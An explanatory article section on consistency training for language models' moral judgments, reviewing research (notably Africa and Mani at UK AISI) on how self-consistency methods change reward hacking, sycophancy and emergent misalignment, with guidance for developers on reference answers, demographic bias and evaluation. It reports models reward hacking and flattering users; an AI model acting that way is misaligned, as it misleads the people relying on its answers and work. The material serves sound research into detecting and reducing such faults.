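- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it matches what the model writes when asked to reason step by step or to use a fixed format.
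- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its answer, then trains it on the answer with the score attached.

BCT and ACT had the largest effects. ACT reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points and BCT by 49, and both reduced emergent misalignment by about 17 points. But sycophancy rose by 19 points with ACT and 10 with BCT, although the BCT rise was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may also have come from a loss of general ability, since a model that can barely answer questions is unlikely to be good at cheating. On a general knowledge test where guessing gets 25%, the models scored 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT.

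The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict the results of Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier study started with ordinary models, whose clean answers were mostly not sycophantic, while their own organisms were often sycophantic even on clean prompts. This explanation fits the idea that training spreads whatever is in the reference answer. It fits Africa and Mani's own example less well, because the clean prompt there asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no user opinion to agree with. Damage to the models may be part of the explanation here too.

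Two other results limit what developers can infer about their own models. With the five methods other than BCT and ACT, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version, which most chatbots resemble. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, so a method that reduces a fault in a small model may increase it in a large one.

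### Picking the highest-scoring answer

Some of these methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved that this makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and that generating more answers to choose from makes it even more common. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to have the fault, this selection makes it less common.

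Suppose the fault is excusing the colleague, and the score is how confident an answer is. Half of the model's answers score high and half score low. It excuses him in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones, so a single random answer has the fault 40% of the time. With two candidates, the chance that at least one scores high is 75%, and the selected answer has the fault with probability

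0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50.

With four candidates, the fault appears in 57.5% of chosen answers. If the model instead excused him in 20% of high-scoring answers and 60% of low-scoring ones, choosing between two candidates would reduce the fault's rate from 40% to 30%.

In the experiments, though, the score was usually only weakly related to misbehaviour. When the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by score, the rate of misbehaviour typically varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. Selecting answers by score should therefore have changed the models little, but they changed a lot. Training on a single answer per prompt, without any selection, also worked about as well as training on the best of several. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking most with one candidate answer per prompt and not at all with eight.

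Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from fine-tuning on the model's own answers, which are distributed differently from what the model would otherwise produce. As a control, they trained models on one answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, as often as most of the consistency methods did. Diverse decoding was an exception, reducing reward hacking by 29 points more than the control.

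By contrast, they attribute the rise in sycophancy to selection and refinement, because the control left average sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), while self-confidence raised it by 4.2 points and self-refinement by 7.8. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because only multi-view consistency was significantly worse in direct comparisons with the control, and most of the methods also sampled their answers more randomly than the control did.

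One possible explanation for why sycophancy survives consistency training is that sycophantic answers follow a template of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking varies from one answer to the next. In support of this, answers from two sizes of Llama differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This evidence is indirect, because two models can differ from each other even if each behaves the same way on every version of a prompt. Still, the idea is a useful warning for moral judgment. If a model excuses senior staff however the user words the case, all its answers agree, and consistency training has nothing to correct.

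### Choosing the reference answer

The clean prompt is the easiest reference to use. Demir and colleagues point out that methods based on it assume that a clean prompt exists and that the model behaves well on it. Their own method compares two matched versions of a prompt, which avoids these assumptions but doesn't determine what the shared answer should be. For example, GPT-5.5 rated abusing a woman to prevent the apocalypse 1.04 on average, and abusing a man for the same reason 6.10. It could become consistent by forbidding both, allowing both or giving both a rating in between.

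A developer could also average the model's answers over many versions of the prompt. This cancels effects that push in opposite directions, such as option order, but keeps any bias that the versions share. For the lenient model, averaging 0.20 on the clean prompt and 0.42 with the bins gives 0.31, still far from the raters' 0.80. The average also depends on which versions are included. If the original model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.80 on the clean prompt and 0.92 on each of nine prompts with unpleasant anecdotes, the average is about 0.91. Training towards that average would carry most of the anecdotes' effect over to the clean prompt.

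Taking a majority vote is riskier. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, with two possible answers and enough samples, the majority is right if the model is right more than half the time and wrong if it is right less than half the time. With five independent answers, the majority is right 68% of the time if each answer has a 0.60 probability of being right, but only 32% of the time if that probability is 0.40. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training on a wrong majority answer can make that answer more common, so that it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

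One remedy, from *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to use the majority answer as a target only when it has a clear lead. This makes sense for mathematics, where *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that winning answers with fewer votes were less likely to be correct. For moral judgments, the rule would discard borderline cases, where distractors matter most, and accept DeepSeek's unanimous 7s.

A human-checked answer is the best reference where people broadly agree. One check of the clean verdict covers every wrapped version of the case, which limits the work. The developer can keep the model's own answer when raters endorse it and replace it when they don't. Answers from a stronger model are not a safe substitute. In one of Africa and Mani's experiments on reward hacking, replacing half of the training answers with a 70-billion-parameter model's answers nearly eliminated the training's benefit, while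 using a smaller model's answers increased it. Africa and Mani offer several explanations but didn't test them, and they didn't try human-checked answers.

Another option is to train towards the answer the model gives after longer reasoning. *PaceReasoner* (2026) does this outside ethics, training a model's brief answers towards the majority of its long ones. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared five models' verdicts on 100 moral cases with little or no reasoning to their verdicts with more. The verdict changed in 1% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and in 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably noise, since repeating the same prompt produced different verdicts in up to 7% of cases. Average reasoning length also ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

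Reasoning made some verdicts less dependent on demographics. With DeepSeek-V3.1, details such as race or occupation changed the verdict in three of ten cases without reasoning and one of ten with it. But Madur's cases have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show that the verdicts improved. Longer reasoning is a sensible way to find doubtful clean answers for people to check.

### When the clean prompt isn't neutral

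A model can still assume a detail that the prompt leaves out. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a review of research on people, reports that readers often take an unspecified person to be a man, and to be White. Models don't always make the same assumptions. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), three models translating text that gave no clue to a person's sex chose masculine forms 75% to 86% of the time. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), models had to guess whether a girl or a boy had written a sentence with no such clue. Two chose "girl" more than 80% of the time, and a third was almost evenly split.

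When a prompt says only "a person", what a model assumes about that person can change its moral judgment. All six models in *When the Top Answer Decides* rated violence for a greater good as more acceptable against a man than against a woman. If such a model takes "a person" to mean a man, training it to always match the answer it gives for "a person" will extend its verdict about men to everyone.

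An older result suggests that this can happen. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) found that GPT-4 gave sacrificing "one person" to prevent a nuclear apocalypse an average rating of 3.61 out of 7, compared with 3.34 for harassing a man and 1.00 for harassing a woman. The acts differ, so these ratings don't prove that GPT-4 pictured the "one person" as a man, but a developer could easily test that by keeping the act the same.

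A model's default answers can also reflect the views of some groups more than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that models asked to rate text without a demographic profile agreed more with White annotators than with Black or Asian ones, and more with college-educated annotators than with less-educated ones.

A related problem is that the clean prompt in the running example tells the model the colleague is a man, because it says he presented the report "as *his* own". *Harsher on Male?* (2026) reports that models can explain the same misconduct differently depending on whether a man or a woman committed it. The developer should write one version about a man, one about a woman and one that doesn't mention the person's sex. If the verdicts agree and are right, any of them can be the reference. If they differ, she should ask raters to judge the act instead of assuming that the version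 with the least information is the fairest.

### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

Human reviewers can't supply one correct verdict when reasonable people disagree. If raters split 60–40 over whether an act is wrong, the developer could train the model to give a stable verdict, a stable distribution of verdicts or a stable account of the considerations.

A stable verdict makes sense when an institution has to act, because people in the same position should get the same treatment. A hospital shouldn't give one patient a kidney and refuse an identical patient because its model sampled a different word. But the institution should choose the rule openly, not adopt whichever verdict the model happened to give. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models tend to give a single recommendation even where people still disagree. Training on the most common clean verdict would strengthen that tendency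 and hide the disagreement from users.

If the target is a distribution and raters split 60–40, the model should answer "wrong" 60% of the time on every version. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) scores a model by the absolute difference between the share of people who call an act acceptable and the share of model answers that do. A model that always answers "wrong" in this case is off by 0.40. RMCT can keep a distribution stable, but it preserves the model's own split, which may differ greatly from the raters'. The developer also has to decide whose split to copy, since another country's raters might divide 30–70.

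A matching distribution guards well against false certainty, but it is a poor way to advise people because a user normally sees only one verdict. If the model answers "wrong" 60% of the time, two users with identical cases will get opposite verdicts 48% of the time, and neither will learn that the question is disputed.

For advice, a stable account of the considerations is usually the better target. The model should raise the same important reasons on each side with and without the bins, and make clear how far people disagree. This is close to Overton pluralism, in which one reply presents the range of reasonable answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes training towards a distribution but says Overton pluralism may be equally valuable in other settings.

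The account doesn't need to follow one moral theory every time. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that holding models to a single ethical framework lowered their accuracy by 7 points, and that they did better when they weighed several. The developer should still measure whether the verdict is stable, since stable reasons don't guarantee that it is. She should also check that the model commits to a verdict in clear cases, because it may learn to answer every question with a list of considerations.

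### Checks before and after training

Before training, the developer should have people judge the model's verdicts on about 200 cases, both clean and wrapped, and fill in the four-way table from the start of this section. If a quarter of the clean verdicts are wrong, an estimate of that rate from 200 cases will have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The developer should then look for patterns in the errors, especially mistakes the model makes however a case is worded, since consistency training is least likely to remove them. Africa and Mani recommend fixing stable faults such as sycophancy before any consistency training.

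If her method picks answers by score, she should also have people compare high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. If the high-scoring answers contain more mistakes, she needs a different score or no selection. UK AISI, the government institute where Africa and Mani work, says some methods of this kind could lead to misalignment and that researchers would ideally identify this in advance.

After training, she should repeat the table on new cases and compare the verdicts with the raters' judgments, not with the reference answers. A lower flip rate isn't enough, because De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made a model more consistent under reordering, but its accuracy on fables fell. She should also test general knowledge, sycophancy and relevant-change pairs, and include a control trained on the model's own unselected answers. She has to do all of this at the model size she plans to release,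 because the results for reward hacking reversed in the largest models.

If the model now gets more cases wrong on both versions, the developer should correct the reference answers and train again from the original model. Another round of training with the trained model's own answers as targets would repeat the mistakes, and they would not show up in the flip rate.
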